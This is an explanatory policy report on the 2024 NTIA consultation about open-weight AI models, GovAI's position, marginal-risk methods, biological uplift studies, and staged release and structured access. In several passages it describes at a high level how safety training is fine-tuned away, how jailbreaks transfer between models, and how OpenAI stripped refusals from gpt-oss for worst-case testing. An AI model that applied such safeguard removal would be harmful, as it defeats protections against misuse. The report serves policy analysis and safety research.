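# GovAI and the 2024 NTIA consultation on open-weight foundation models

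## What NTIA asked and what is known of GovAI's reply

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how government should treat powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA is the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation, had published a paper on the same question about five months earlier. The paper argued that the risks of publishing the weights of some near-future models might outweigh the benefits. In its July 2024 report to the president, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

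### What changes when weights become public

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. During training, the developer feeds the model a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs serve the developer's purpose. Anyone with the trained weights, the code to run them and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model.

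Many developers therefore keep their weights private and let customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send inputs and receive outputs. People in the field call this a closed model. An open-weight model has weights that the public can download. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the consultation, calls this an "open foundation model" and describes what follows when a developer publishes the weights.

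Other people can change an open-weight model. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, such as text in a language it handles badly. Other methods need no new data. Users can store the weights at lower precision, delete some of them, or merge several models into one. All of these methods take far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to widen.

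Most such changes are useful, but the same techniques can remove safeguards. NTIA cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, a chatbot model from Meta, for less than $200, and the model performed as well as before. By comparison, the report puts the cost of training GPT-4, a much larger model, at around $100 million. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Gene therapists routinely use those viruses, so the case is better evidence of how easy such fine-tuning is than of any harm. Still, a developer who leaves a dangerous ability out of a model cannot stop people who download the model from trying to add it.

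Once a model's weights are public, its developer also loses the ability to monitor how people use it. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Had the weights been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without using OpenAI's systems. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument because it sells access to closed models, but the loss of oversight is real. Some users want open weights because outsiders can't monitor them. A hospital or a bank, for example, can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending confidential records to anyone.

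Finally, release is permanent. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, but people who already have the files can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Very large models, though, tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal takedown request has more force than it does against a private laptop. The code-hosting company GitHub also pointed out in its comment that most of what people post online stays obscure. Neither fact gives the developer back any control. Much of the case for caution is that a developer can reverse a mistaken decision to withhold a model but not a mistaken decision to publish it.

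The safeguards on closed models can also fail. Users can "jailbreak" a model by finding a prompt that gets round its safeguards, and some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, which can weaken the safeguards. NTIA judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. Much of the consultation was about marginal risk, which is how much extra danger this adds compared with closed models and older technology.

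### The Executive Order and the request for comment

The consultation originated in Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, to ask industry, academics, civil society and others about dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. The Secretary then had to report to the president on risks, benefits and possible regulation.

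The order defines a dual-use foundation model by several conditions, and a model must meet all of them:

- The developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, a method in which the model learns from raw data without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters (in practice, weights).
- It works across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

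The order's examples of such tasks are making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically discovering vulnerabilities, and evading human control by deception. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards against these uses.

The words about easy modification matter most for open weights, because open weights allow modification. The size condition is harder to defend. It excludes Evo, which has about 7 billion parameters, and the largest version of the image generator Stable Diffusion then in wide use, which has about 3 billion. People had used modified versions of Stable Diffusion to make pornographic images of real people without their consent. NTIA still invited comments on smaller models. It also applied the risk condition loosely. In its report, it used "foundation model"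 as a synonym for the longer term and counted Mixtral 8x7B as dual-use.

NTIA posted its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on its website on 21 February. The Federal Register (2024), the US government's official gazette, published it on 26 February under docket number NTIA-2023-0009. Comments were due by 27 March, thirty days after that publication.

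NTIA first asked how to define "widely available", and whether the definition could be a number of recipients, such as 10,000 or a million. It asked how long open models take to match closed ones, and whether that lag would change. On risk, it asked what new threats open weights might create, and how those compare with the threats from closed models and from other software. On benefits, it asked about competition, research, safety work, equity and national security. Technical questions covered tests for dangerous models, safeguards that might survive release, and ways to regain control of weights already in circulation. The last groups of questions, on law and government, covered licences, the duties of hosting sites, cooperation with other countries, and whether the executive order's cutoff of 10^26 computing operations in training would remain a useful measure of risk.

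Some of these questions closely match GovAI's published work. Besides the comparison with closed models, NTIA asked whether there were "promising prospective forms or modes of access" with a better balance of benefit and risk, which staged release and structured access are meant to offer. NTIA also asked how companies or governments should decide how available a given model should be.

### Who replied

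On 5 April NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments. Aaronson (2025) counted 326 after removing duplicates in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, a study of public participation in the consultation. Individuals wrote 241 of them, or 74 per cent. Firms sent 30, think tanks and research groups 25, non-profits and charities 17, and trade associations 9. The other 4 fitted no category.

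Commenters differed widely on open weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley (MIRI 2024) wrote mainly about the risk that people lose control of powerful autonomous systems. Anthony Barrett, in a comment that NTIA's report quotes, wanted developers to start with restricted access and publish weights only after enough time had passed without substantial harm. The software company Databricks thought open weights should be allowed "even at the frontier level". The Johns Hopkins centre took a middle position. It thought the biological risks were grave enough for the government to have export controls on open models ready, but it did not ask for them to be imposed immediately.

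Aaronson is severely critical of the consultation. She counts about 52 questions, of which most people answered one or two, and finds that NTIA did little to publicise the request, so the replies came mostly from people with a direct stake. Most commenters, on her reading, favoured open-source AI while worrying about its risks. A 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people lends some support to her account of who replied, since only 23 per cent supported open-sourcing powerful models and 47 per cent were against, though the question mentioned biological weapons among the opponents' arguments. Her further charge that NTIA barely referred to the comments goes too far, because NTIA's report quotes dozens of them by name in its 286 endnotes, some at length.

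### GovAI and its 2023 paper

The text of GovAI's submission was not available, so this report bases its account of GovAI's position on GovAI's published papers. NTIA's endnotes do not name a comment from GovAI, but they cite only some of the replies, so little can be inferred from the omission about what GovAI sent or how NTIA received it.

NTIA demonstrably read GovAI's earlier work. The central text is *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which dates from 29 September 2023, a month before the Executive Order. Elizabeth Seger of GovAI led the paper. Some of its twenty-two authors worked elsewhere, including two at IAPS, another policy institute. GovAI published the paper, and it is good evidence of how GovAI's researchers saw the problem, but weaker evidence of an institutional position than a signed submission would be.

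The paper discusses whether developers should share increasingly capable models, and if so how. It defines open-sourcing as making a model's architecture and weights freely available for anyone to modify, study, build on and use. This is looser than programmers' definition, which concerns source code and licences, but it fits what NTIA asked about.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* accepts that openness has done substantially more good than harm for most software, and for most AI so far, because it lets outsiders check the work, speeds up progress, and spreads control over the technology beyond a few companies. But the paper predicts that some highly capable models "likely to be developed in the near future" may carry risks extreme enough to outweigh these benefits. It concludes that developers should not open-source such models, "at least not initially".

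Seger and colleagues argue that the good record of open-source software does not settle whether model weights should be open, partly because of how flaws are repaired. When someone finds a flaw in an open program, the maintainers can publish a fix and users can install it. With foundation models, they argue, it is harder to make sure that improvements reach the people building on them, and flaws are likely to spread further because so many products can rely on one general-purpose model. A defender of open weights can reply that closed models also have flaws, and that fewer outsiders are able to find them. Seger and colleagues accept that outside scrutiny is valuable, but argue that developers can arrange a good part of it without giving the weights to everyone.

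The conclusion covers only some models and does not call for withdrawing anything that was already public in 2023. The words "at least not initially" leave room for a later release. Someone who thinks that extreme risks are decades away could accept the whole argument and keep publishing weights. The main disagreement is over how soon those risks will arrive, and over whether developers should have to show that a model is safe enough before release or critics should have to show that it is not.

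The recommendations are for developers, standard-setting bodies and governments. They aim to establish safe practices for sharing models and to keep the benefits of open source where that is safe. For models too risky to open-source, the authors propose other ways to pursue those benefits. Developers could give researchers, auditors and companies that build on a model the kinds of access their work requires, set up secure collaborations, and involve more people in decisions about how AI is developed, evaluated and governed. The authors admit that these alternatives have shortcomings.

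The paper has been cited on both the benefits and the risks of open models. NTIA's request cites it in a passage on how open models could help "less resourced actors" and spread access to AI. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, cited it in its comment to support the claim that a wide community of users finds bugs and biases that would otherwise go unnoticed. NTIA's July report draws on it to show that a jailbreak researchers discovered on Meta's open Llama 2 also worked on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude. On that evidence, publishing one company's weights can weaken the safeguards on another company's model, a harm that the developer deciding whether to publish does not bear.

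## Marginal risk: what open weights add

The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the harm to expect if the developer publishes them, minus the harm to expect under some alternative. The alternative is called the baseline. In symbols:

marginal risk = E[harm | open weights] − E[harm | baseline]

E stands for expected value, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. At most one of the two situations will happen, so nobody can observe marginal risk directly. Marginal risk is also undefined until someone specifies the baseline.

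The marginal risk of open weights depends on what they are compared with. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people want to commit the same crime and every success does equal harm. With web search alone, 20 of them succeed. With a closed model 30 succeed, and with open weights 50. Open weights therefore add 30 successes compared with web search, but 20 compared with a closed model. Two analysts could agree on every fact and still report different marginal risks. They could also disagree about the closed model. If its safeguards are easy to get round, perhaps 45 people succeed with it, and open weights add only 5.

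### A six-step method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a detailed method for such comparisons in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, dated 27 February 2024, the day after NTIA's request appeared in the Federal Register. Most of the 25 authors were academics or worked for non-profits, but some worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The paper covers only deliberate misuse, not scenarios in which AI systems take control.

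The method has six steps, which the authors adapted from threat modelling in computer security. One of their two worked cases is the making of sexual images of real people without consent:

1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Here they are mostly individuals and online groups, who target public figures and people they know.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People have long used Photoshop for this, and users of one Telegram bot made more than 100,000 such images with older techniques.
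3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. People have fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, and once such a version exists, non-experts can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Developers of closed image models can enforce safeguards against this.
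5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the new risk. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them spreading. Authorities and hosting sites can still act against versions that someone has tuned for this purpose.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the old ones.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk here. They reach the opposite conclusion about their other case, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had good tools, the authors knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model, and defenders can run the same models with better access to their own systems. That conclusion assumes that defenders keep their advantage as models improve, so it needs rechecking with each generation.

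*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* also applies its six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds the analysis incomplete in six. It marks one of the six, the discussion of cyberattacks in the GovAI paper by Seger and colleagues, as lacking evidence of marginal risk. It adds that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, only insufficient on its own. The criticism is fair, but it has less force against the GovAI paper, which was mainly about models nobody had built yet. *Societal Impact* also acknowledges that its method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

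### Three conditions and a drifting baseline

NTIA made marginal risk the test for its whole report, and found that commenters generally agreed with the approach. Under its definition, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to count as dual-use foundation models.
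- It comes from future open models, over and above the open models already in circulation.

The last condition applies to proposals to restrict weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction works best on models that are still unpublished. Blocking a model achieves little if it is no more dangerous than one anybody can download today.

Each condition sets a different baseline, and the last baseline changes over time. In the invented example, the model with which 50 people succeed could be the fifth in a series of open releases, perhaps by five different developers.

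| Open release | Successes per 1,000 | Added to the previous level | Added to the closed model's 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 38 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 42 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 46 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 50 | 4 | 20 |

A regulator who compares each model with the one before sees an increase of 4 every time and may well approve all five, even though together they add 20. No single release stands out as the mistake. One remedy is to compare every model with the same fixed baseline. Another is to cap total risk. A limit of 40 successes would have stopped the third release.

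NTIA anticipated part of this problem. It wrote that comparing marginal risks does not make it "wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems exist, and that the risks of both open and closed models need managing. This is the right reply, but it is a caveat to the three conditions, which would not themselves stop the series in the table.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes AI organisations that rely on marginal risk without a shared baseline, and companies that measure themselves against their competitors' models. Most mature safety-critical industries instead judge a system against criteria fixed in advance. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), nobody has yet set out such thresholds for open-weight models.

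The other weakness is timing, because most research on what models can do uses models that developers have already released. NTIA accepted that such research provides a baseline but reveals little about the next model, and that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model was out. A government that waits for proof will act late whenever abilities jump between generations, but one that acts on forecasts will sometimes restrict models that would have done no harm.

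### GovAI's argument about future models

Seger and colleagues chose to argue from forecasts. Their main comparison is between open weights and access through a service that the developer controls.

They start from what models may become able to do. By extreme risks they mean significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, such as from biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. In 2023 they thought existing models had arguably not crossed the threshold for the worst of these risks, but that it was prudent to assume the next generation could. They cite a warning from the AI company Anthropic that the effect of language models on biological misuse was "likely small today" but could become real within two to three years. Much of the case depends on the premise that models may become this capable, because the remaining premises alone support caution about ordinary crimes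 such as fraud, but not about catastrophe.

The next premise is that safeguards can be removed cheaply, as they were in the experiment on Llama 2-Chat. Seger and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but costs about $4 an hour to run. They add that giving a model new dangerous abilities is harder than removing certain safeguards, because it takes suitable data and more skill.

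Later work supports them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and concludes that protections can at best make tampering burdensome. There has been some progress on such protections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an experiment in which developers filtered text about biological hazards out of the training data. The resulting model resisted attempts to teach it the missing material more than ten times better than models protected by methods applied after training. Other leading methods, which try to make a trained model forget, failed after several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

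Release is also irreversible, and Seger and colleagues add that users have less reason to install a later safety update than an ordinary software update. Ordinary updates usually make software work better, whereas a safety update to a model often removes an ability, and the people who want that ability will keep the old version.

Seger and colleagues' last premise is that defences may not keep pace with misuse. They draw on Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's study of when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. That depends on whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how well each can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how easily those fixes spread. For ordinary software, publication tends to favour defenders, partly because attackers often find flaws anyway and a patch usually closes the hole completely. With AI models,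 researchers often can't identify the cause of a failure, fixes tend to be partial, and some misuse calls for changes outside the model. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and expect the balance to differ between models and uses, which is consistent with the two cases Kapoor and colleagues worked through.

Open weights are probably riskier than controlled access to the same model, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot reverse the release. How much riskier depends on what the model can do and how well other people can defend against it. In 2023, the GovAI paper could offer only forecasts on both points.

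### An experiment on biological attack plans

The evidence available to NTIA in 2024 was thin. One of the few controlled experiments came from RAND, an American research institute. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had twelve teams of three researchers play the part of attackers. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, while two teams had the internet and one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work for up to 80 hours.

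Four biology experts and four security experts then rated each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9. The researchers combined the biological and operational scores using a geometric mean, which gives a low result when a plan scores well on one and very poorly on the other. Plans made with a language model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for those made without one. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

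The experiment had so few teams that it could have missed a real effect. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models could have lowered the teams' scores by about 1.2 points or raised them by about 0.8. Differences between teams probably mattered more than the models did. An extra team of people experienced with language models and skilled at getting round safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all, though only four experts judged its plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other scores. Mouton and colleagues attributed the result to that team's careful reading of the scientific literature rather than to the model. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither this experiment nor a similar one should count as conclusive.

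A bigger limitation for the debate on open weights is that the teams used the models through a chat window, and one of the two models refused many detailed questions. In terms of the invented example, the study compares the 20 people who succeed with web search to the 30 who succeed with a safeguarded model, but does not estimate the 50.

NTIA wrote that no current model, closed or open, gave uplift (a real improvement in what a person can do) on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with what was on the internet. The endnote to that sentence cites no supporting test, only a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold. It would have been safer to write that nobody had demonstrated uplift. Even in January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk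 of open models.

### A worst-case test of an open-weight model

OpenAI tried to estimate the added risk of releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models before it published them in August 2025. Other developers had mostly reported how often the released version of a model refused unsafe requests, which is of limited use when an attacker can change the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead made copies of the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

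Further training brought gpt-oss's refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. The researchers then trained it for skill in biology and in cyberattacks, and compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models from Chinese developers. On four internal biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. On a second set of tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1, the only rival open model in that comparison. In cybersecurity it never beat o3, and no model could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. The cybersecurity results date from mid-2025, and models have become far more capable since.

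OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the release decision. Could an attacker bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards making a known threat? Would releasing the model significantly advance the biological abilities of open models? OpenAI's safety group answered no to the first. On the second, OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Asking both questions is better than asking only the second, because a fixed threshold does not change as other developers release models.

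The choice of baselines affected the result in both directions. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, in effect assuming that attackers always defeat a closed model's safeguards. This makes the closed model look more dangerous and the added risk from open weights smaller. But they did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, which makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it may have been. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were noisy, the training sets were small and the tests mostly used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. They thought the marginal risk was small, but warned that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any single release making a clear jump.

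### Does the 2024 judgement still hold?

Trials with human participants give more direct evidence of harm than test scores do, because they compare what people manage to do with and without a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) treats such trials as the direct way to measure marginal uplift, but finds misuse testing as a whole immature and often opaque.

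*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a large trial of this kind in a real laboratory, where novices attempted a series of tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 novices with language models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The models did seem to help with one step, growing cells. Among people who stayed for the whole study, 80 per cent of those with a model succeeded at it, compared with 63 per cent of the others.

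The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. It is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. In the invented example, open weights raise the success rate from 2 per cent to 5 per cent, which matters a lot if the crime is a biological attack. In a trial of this size, that increase would mean one or two successes in one group and about four in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

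Even a precise measure of uplift has to be converted into expected harm. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts this using historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. In one of its scenarios, the share of science graduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza rises by ten percentage points. The definition of marginal risk requires this kind of calculation, but the result can be no more reliable than the guesses about how many people would try.

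Other evidence points towards uplift. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Their report came from RAND, which had published the null result a year earlier. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology, about two years after Anthropic warned that the danger might be two to three years away. The classification shows that OpenAI would no longer assume its best model gave novices no meaningful help, though it is not a trial result.

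So NTIA's sentence no longer holds for current models in general, though it was a reasonable reading of weak evidence in July 2024. The size of the uplift is still disputed. The case is less clear for open-weight models, because gpt-oss, a strong one, tested below the High threshold in August 2025. That margin was unlikely to last, because Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

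*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models has not yet happened, and warns against reading this as evidence of safety. That warning is slightly too strong. Years without a catastrophe are some evidence that the models available during that time are safe, but very little evidence that more capable ones would be.

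## Staged release and structured access

Developers who cannot tell how dangerous a model's weights would be in public hands have options between publishing everything at once and keeping everything secret. In a staged release, they release the model in steps and look for harm between steps. Under structured access, they let people use or study the model under the developer's controls without handing over the weights. A staged release may end with the weights being published, while structured access may last for the model's lifetime.

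Staged release makes sense when waiting will give defenders time they need to prepare, or when early use will show what the model can do. Structured access is suited to capabilities that will stay dangerous in some people's hands no matter how long release is delayed.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, through an API, downloadable and fully open. Staged release fits the list awkwardly because it is a schedule, which a developer can use to move through several of the other levels. Still, the list shows that there are several options between fully closed and fully open. NTIA cited it in the request for comment, and some replies took a similar view. The Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America (OTI, 2024) described openness as a gradient. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations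 to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) favoured staged release and structured access over a choice between two extremes.

### GPT-2, released in four sizes

The standard example of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published the weights of the smallest immediately and the rest over the next nine months.

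| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse on websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Its staff found discussion of misuse and only a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse. These people seemed to understand little about the technology, and the discussion had died down by mid-May, as press attention faded. This method could only detect people who discuss their plans in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-backed groups are much harder to monitor, and they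 knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

Four outside research groups studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell University picked the most readable of the model's fake news stories and asked people to judge them. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66 per cent of the time. Stories from the two larger models scored around 75 per cent, about the same as real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller gap between the two largest models than between the middle two, which suggested that publishing the largest would add relatively little. Findings from the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism were less reassuring. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing and got text that kept to each ideology.

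OpenAI also measured how easily software could recognise GPT-2's writing. Its simple detector was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model and 74 per cent for the largest, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By November, a better detector had reached about 95 per cent on the largest model. The delay therefore gave OpenAI time to build a useful defence, although OpenAI warned that publishing the detector could help people evade it.

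Much of the evidence about the largest model came from researchers who had access to it or its outputs before release, and couldn't have come from watching the public use the smaller ones. Larger models can have abilities that smaller ones lack, so seeing little misuse in the first stage is only limited evidence about the next. The case also didn't show whether staging can stop a release. OpenAI said that real-world misuse would affect its release timing, but its report sets no threshold at which it would have withheld the next model.

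Other developers can also cut the waiting period short. Before OpenAI published its largest GPT-2 model, students at Brown University had released a similar one, partly to prove that they could. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish the replica after talking to other researchers. Hugging Face (2024) told NTIA that open equivalents had followed prominent closed models. Once rivals have had time to catch up, a developer gains little by continuing to withhold its weights.

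Another weakness of GPT-2's staged release was that each stage published weights irreversibly. In GovAI's 2023 paper, Seger and colleagues propose putting successively larger versions behind an API, so that the developer can add protections or withdraw a version. They suggest that if the developer has to add many safeguards between stages, that is strong evidence against publishing the weights, because people who downloaded the model could remove all of those safeguards. This is more useful than counting incidents, since it uses behaviour on a controlled service to predict what would happen without the controls. The prediction will probably be too optimistic, because people who know that a company is watching have reason to keep their most harmful uses for a private copy.

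Staging also delays the benefits to the public, and a developer's competitors may win customers in the meantime unless regulation requires everyone to follow the same process.

### How structured access works

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file people can copy and a tool people can use. A developer can let people use the model in certain ways without giving them the file.

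Responding to a debate about which parts of AI research to publish, Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, argued that developers cannot make a model safe by publishing only some of its parts. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text, by releasing the model without the code that turns its calculations into words. Users who found substitute code online could do everything with the model, while the rest couldn't get any text out of it, and no partial release would have allowed only the good uses.

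Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They can be built into the software, such as a filter on outputs, or into the procedure for getting access. To keep a model out of medical diagnosis, for instance, a developer could turn away customers who want it for that purpose, without removing medical text from its training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model or building their own version, either of which would let them avoid the use controls. Keeping the weights private is the main way to do this. Limiting the number of queries also helps, because a rival can train a copy on a model's answers.

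Shevlane points out that GPT-2's release was not structured access by this definition. Anyone could modify the published versions, and limiting model size is a crude control because smaller models are also worse at harmless tasks.

The simplest form of structured access is a monitored service. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, it allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. OpenAI could see what customers did, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules later.

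A service can also offer fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a private version of the model on the customer's data and runs it for them. This gives customers some of the adaptability of open weights, and the developer can still refuse dangerous requests. But fine-tuning through an API can weaken safeguards, so the developer has to check what customers send.

Vetted researchers may need deeper access to a model, for example for interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal calculations. Shevlane suggests that researchers could upload their analysis software, which the developer would run on the model before sending back the results. Approved researchers might instead examine the model's internals directly and agree not to share anything that would help someone copy it. Seger and colleagues add gated download, in which named people receive the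 weights and run them on their own machines. This gives a few people nearly all the freedom of open weights, but one leak could make the weights public. Seger and colleagues therefore want developers to vet recipients, keep records of them and, where feasible, put a unique fingerprint in each copy.

### What the alternatives keep and lose

Seger and colleagues consider how else developers could provide the main benefits of openness. For outside scrutiny, they suggest independent auditors and red teams, groups that try to make a model produce harmful output before criminals do. The Alignment Research Center did this for GPT-4 before its release, largely by sending it prompts. Such arrangements let experts test a model before it can cause harm, but they leave out people nobody thought to invite. Developers may also choose friendly auditors, so Seger and colleagues want governments to consider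 requiring audits of large, potentially dangerous models, and want auditors to publish their findings or share them with a government overseer.

Bounties pay members of the public to report problems, which restores some of the outside testing that restricted access limits. An early OpenAI trial offered $20,000 in API credit and drew more than 1,500 submissions, but few revealed anything OpenAI's own testers had missed. Those testers may have been thorough, or outsiders may have been unable to find much more by typing into a chat window. If the second explanation is right, the trial is weak evidence that bounties can replace access to the weights.

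The case for wider participation depends on what people want to do. Seger and colleagues think openness helps most with finding new applications and less with advancing the most capable models, because few outsiders have the computing power, data and staff for that. For new applications they propose plugins, which connect a model to other services and could be reviewed by the developer or an auditor before publication. A plugin is enough for someone who wants a model to search a library catalogue, but not for a hospital that cannot let patient records leave its own computers. A gated download might work for the hospital. In both cases people can build only what the developer permits, and small projects may not get through the application process.

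Their argument about shared control is more contentious. Publishing weights lets people use a model as they like, but it gives the public little say over what companies build or which rules apply. It may even strengthen the original developer, which can adopt outsiders' improvements and hire the people who made them. Shevlane similarly argues that wider availability doesn't always help the less powerful, since employees can't simply use workplace surveillance software on their boss.

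Seger and colleagues would rather give the public a direct voice. Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot could advise on release decisions, and people chosen the same way could help select a company's oversight board. A trust run by a representative committee could hold a "golden share", which can outvote all other shares. These schemes could influence decisions that open weights don't affect. But an advisory assembly can't let people ignore a developer they distrust, as open weights do. A company also has little commercial reason to create a share that outvotes its owners. At least without legislation, Seger and colleagues' substitutes for open weights are less convincing for shared control than for the other benefits they discuss.

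### Research, gatekeepers and stopping rules

Some research is difficult or impossible through an ordinary API. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who were studying how a certain kind of training affects a model. They had to leave out a comparison of GPT-3 with its successor InstructGPT because they couldn't tell whether that training was the only difference between the two. MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI benchmarks, told NTIA that developers must remain able to publish weights for the sake of safety across the field.

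Seger and colleagues support "research APIs", which would give trusted researchers more information and more freedom to fine-tune than current interfaces do. They also argued in 2023 that interpretability methods could not yet cope with the largest models, so publishing those models would not help interpretability research much. That argument weakens as the methods improve. Better interfaces work well for researchers who know what they need, but some discoveries come from looking at parts of a model that nobody thought to ask about.

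Controlled access also gives the developer power over who studies its model and what they publish. Researchers may avoid publishing results that embarrass the developer for fear of losing access, and the developer may favour researchers whose work helps its business. Seger and colleagues cite the problem of "independence by permissions", where academics do rigorous work but the developer's access rules determine which questions they can study. Under OpenAI's GPT-2 agreements, partners had to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and could not publish without its approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreements also limited OpenAI's liability but not the partners'.

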